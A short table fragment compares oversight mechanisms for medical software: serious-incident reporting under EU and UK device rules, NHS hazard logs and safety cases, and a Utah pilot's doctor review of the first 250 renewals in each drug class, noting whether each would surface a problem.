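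| Reports of serious incidents and rising trends | EU and UK device rules | Yes, if someone connects the injury with the software |
| A hazard log and safety case | NHS standards in England | Yes, if the manufacturer or hospital lists the hazard |
| Doctors' review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class | Utah pilot | No |
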